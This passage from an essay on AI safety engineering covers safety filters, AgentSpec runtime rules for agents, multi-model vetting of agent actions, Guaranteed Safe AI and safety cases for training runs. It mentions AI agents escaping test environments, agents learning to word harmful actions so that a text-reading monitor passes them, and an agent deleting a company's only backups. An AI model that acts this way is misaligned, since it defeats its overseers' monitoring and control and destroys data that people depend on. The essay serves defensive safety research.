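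Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach. They assume a perfect filter, which changes a command only if the command would take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. The main idea is short:

1. A controller that always gives safe commands passes through the filter unchanged. The best controller with the filter is therefore at least as good as the best safe controller.
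2. Whatever a controller commands, the filter lets only safe commands through. The combination of controller and filter therefore behaves like a safe controller, and cannot be better than the best one.
3. The two are equally good.

A controller can be optimal in the sense of the theorem and still propose dangerous commands, depending completely on its filter to correct them. If the filter turns two commands into the same safe one, both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the command that was already safe. Real filters need safety margins, so they intervene earlier than a perfect one and may reduce performance.

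*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the safety override and its penalty from three simulated control tasks. By one measure, the controllers then strayed about twice as far on a cart that balances a pole and three times as far on a quadrotor. Because the experiment removed both together, it cannot show which mattered more.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same safety filter they use in service and learn to avoid needless interventions. But the part of the filter that judges commands and the fallback controller are both learned. The filter may work well, but it is not the verified component that the Simplex argument depends on. Engineers would have to prove properties of these networks or put another monitor beneath the filter.

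### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. A safety filter for a train checks a few numbers, but a filter for an agent may have to check any program that the agent can write and its computer can run.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies runtime enforcement to language-model agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

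The researchers tested rules for three kinds of agent. One rule stopped a simulated household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. The rules cut the share of dangerous tasks the robot carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law.

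The third agent wrote and ran programs. The researchers gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, 58 programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Without those 58, the rules flagged 91%. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent's run took 25 seconds on average.

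After a rule flagged a program, the researchers took the user's place and decided whether to let it run. The rules therefore narrowed down what a person had to read. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so the figures above do not show that the rules alone could tell which programs were harmful. The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are weaker evidence of how the rules would handle risks that nobody had described.

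To reduce the work, Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the reported recall was 71%, so the rules missed about three dangerous cases in ten. One rule did not cover putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. A rule about important system files protected only the files named in the examples.

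### Commands that break no rule

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a command that an ordinary rule would allow. An agent has to free space on a company's backup disk. It finds a directory called "active", assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. The agent has permission to delete files there and the command is correctly written, but the directory held the company's only usable restore points.

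Engineers could add a rule against deleting that directory, but the rule they want is "do not delete anything the company still needs". The command alone does not show whether it breaks that rule, because that depends on what the files are for, whether other copies exist and what may go wrong later. The engineers therefore have to settle for a narrower rule that a monitor can check, such as requiring a second copy before any deletion.

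The same harm can also take many forms. A rule that looks for the usual delete command will miss a program that overwrites the files with zeros or changes the encryption key. Schneider similarly warned that a program can send a message in many ways.

He and Yu propose that several language models judge each action before a separate gate carries it out. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto an action. He and Yu report that, in tests on 500 scenarios, this reduced approvals of unsafe actions from 18.5% with one model to 0.3%. The median delay was about 1.5 to 4 seconds.

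If three models each approved 18.5% of unsafe actions and made their mistakes independently, all three would approve about 0.6%. A result as low as 0.3% is therefore plausible only if the models' mistakes overlap little or the vetoes work well. But language models share training data and may misunderstand "active" in the same way. He and Yu recognise this problem and estimate how often the models fail together. They left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, although judgements about meaning matter most in them.

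Stopping an agent does not always make the system safe. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, some customers' records may be in the old system and some in the new. Engineers can avoid this by making the agent copy the records first, check the copy and keep the old system until the new one works. Like the edit automaton that held back a customer's charge, this delays the irreversible step, but it cannot undo one the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

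Narrower permissions are the best solution where engineers can use them. An agent without access to the backup disk cannot delete the backups, however it interprets "active". This is the old idea of the reference monitor, and it works only if the monitor covers every route to the disk. That is difficult in practice. In 2026, AI agents left the test environments meant to contain them on several occasions. Tight permissions also limit what an agent can do, and an agent assigned to manage backups needs access to them.

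### Guarantees and safety cases

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI. The approach needs a world model, which describes how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. This resembles Rushby's pattern A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, with the world model supplying the assumptions.

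Applied to the chemical vessel, the approach would use a world model containing the equations for temperature and pressure, and a specification requiring the pressure to stay below 20 bar. An AI system would propose a schedule for feeding the vessel, and the verifier would check a proof that the pressure never exceeds the limit under that schedule. Nobody would have to prove anything about the AI system itself, because the proof concerns the schedule.

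Critics doubt that this will work for agents that deal with people, companies or living organisms. For the backup agent, the world model would have to include what the files are for and who will need them, and the specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof. A correct proof based on a wrong model would still allow the deletion, just as a proof about a train's measured speed does not help if the wheels are sliding.

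Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact if it is cautious. DO-333 accepts a formal model that includes behaviour the real software cannot produce, and a world model could likewise allow for more outcomes than are possible. This works for a reaction vessel because engineers can put limits on the heat the reaction gives off. A model that allowed for everything people might do with an agent's output would probably rule out nearly every useful action. Zheng and colleagues, who write about machines such as cars and drones, would confine formal reasoning to components and properties for which people can state what is correct and check it independently.

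In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models. A safety case for an aircraft covers a finished design in a stated use, but before a training run the model does not exist and nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. The safety case would therefore have to rely largely on the controls around the model. It would have to show that the model cannot reach outside systems while it learns, that monitors will detect an attempt to do so, and that people can stop the run in time.

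Training is easier to stop safely than a flight, because developers can usually pause it and leave the saved model on a disk. That is a reasonable safe state if nothing has already escaped. But developers have to be careful about penalizing a model for setting off the monitor. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, the filter used the spacecraft's true speed, so the controller could avoid the penalty only by flying safely. If a monitor judges an agent by the text it writes, the agent can also avoid the penalty by learning to describe a harmful action in a way the monitor accepts.

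Experience in service will not easily fill the gaps in such an argument. Downer attributes the safety of airliners to slow changes and long service, and language models lack both. OpenAI o1 was the state of the art when Wang and colleagues tested it in early 2025, and developers have since replaced it several times. Agents can gather experience quickly. A service that handled a million tasks a day would complete 4.6 million in less than five days, and if none failed, that would be enough to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one task in a million fails. But somebody would have to recognise every failure, and a company may not discover that its backups are gone until it needs them, when the agent may already be running on a different model.
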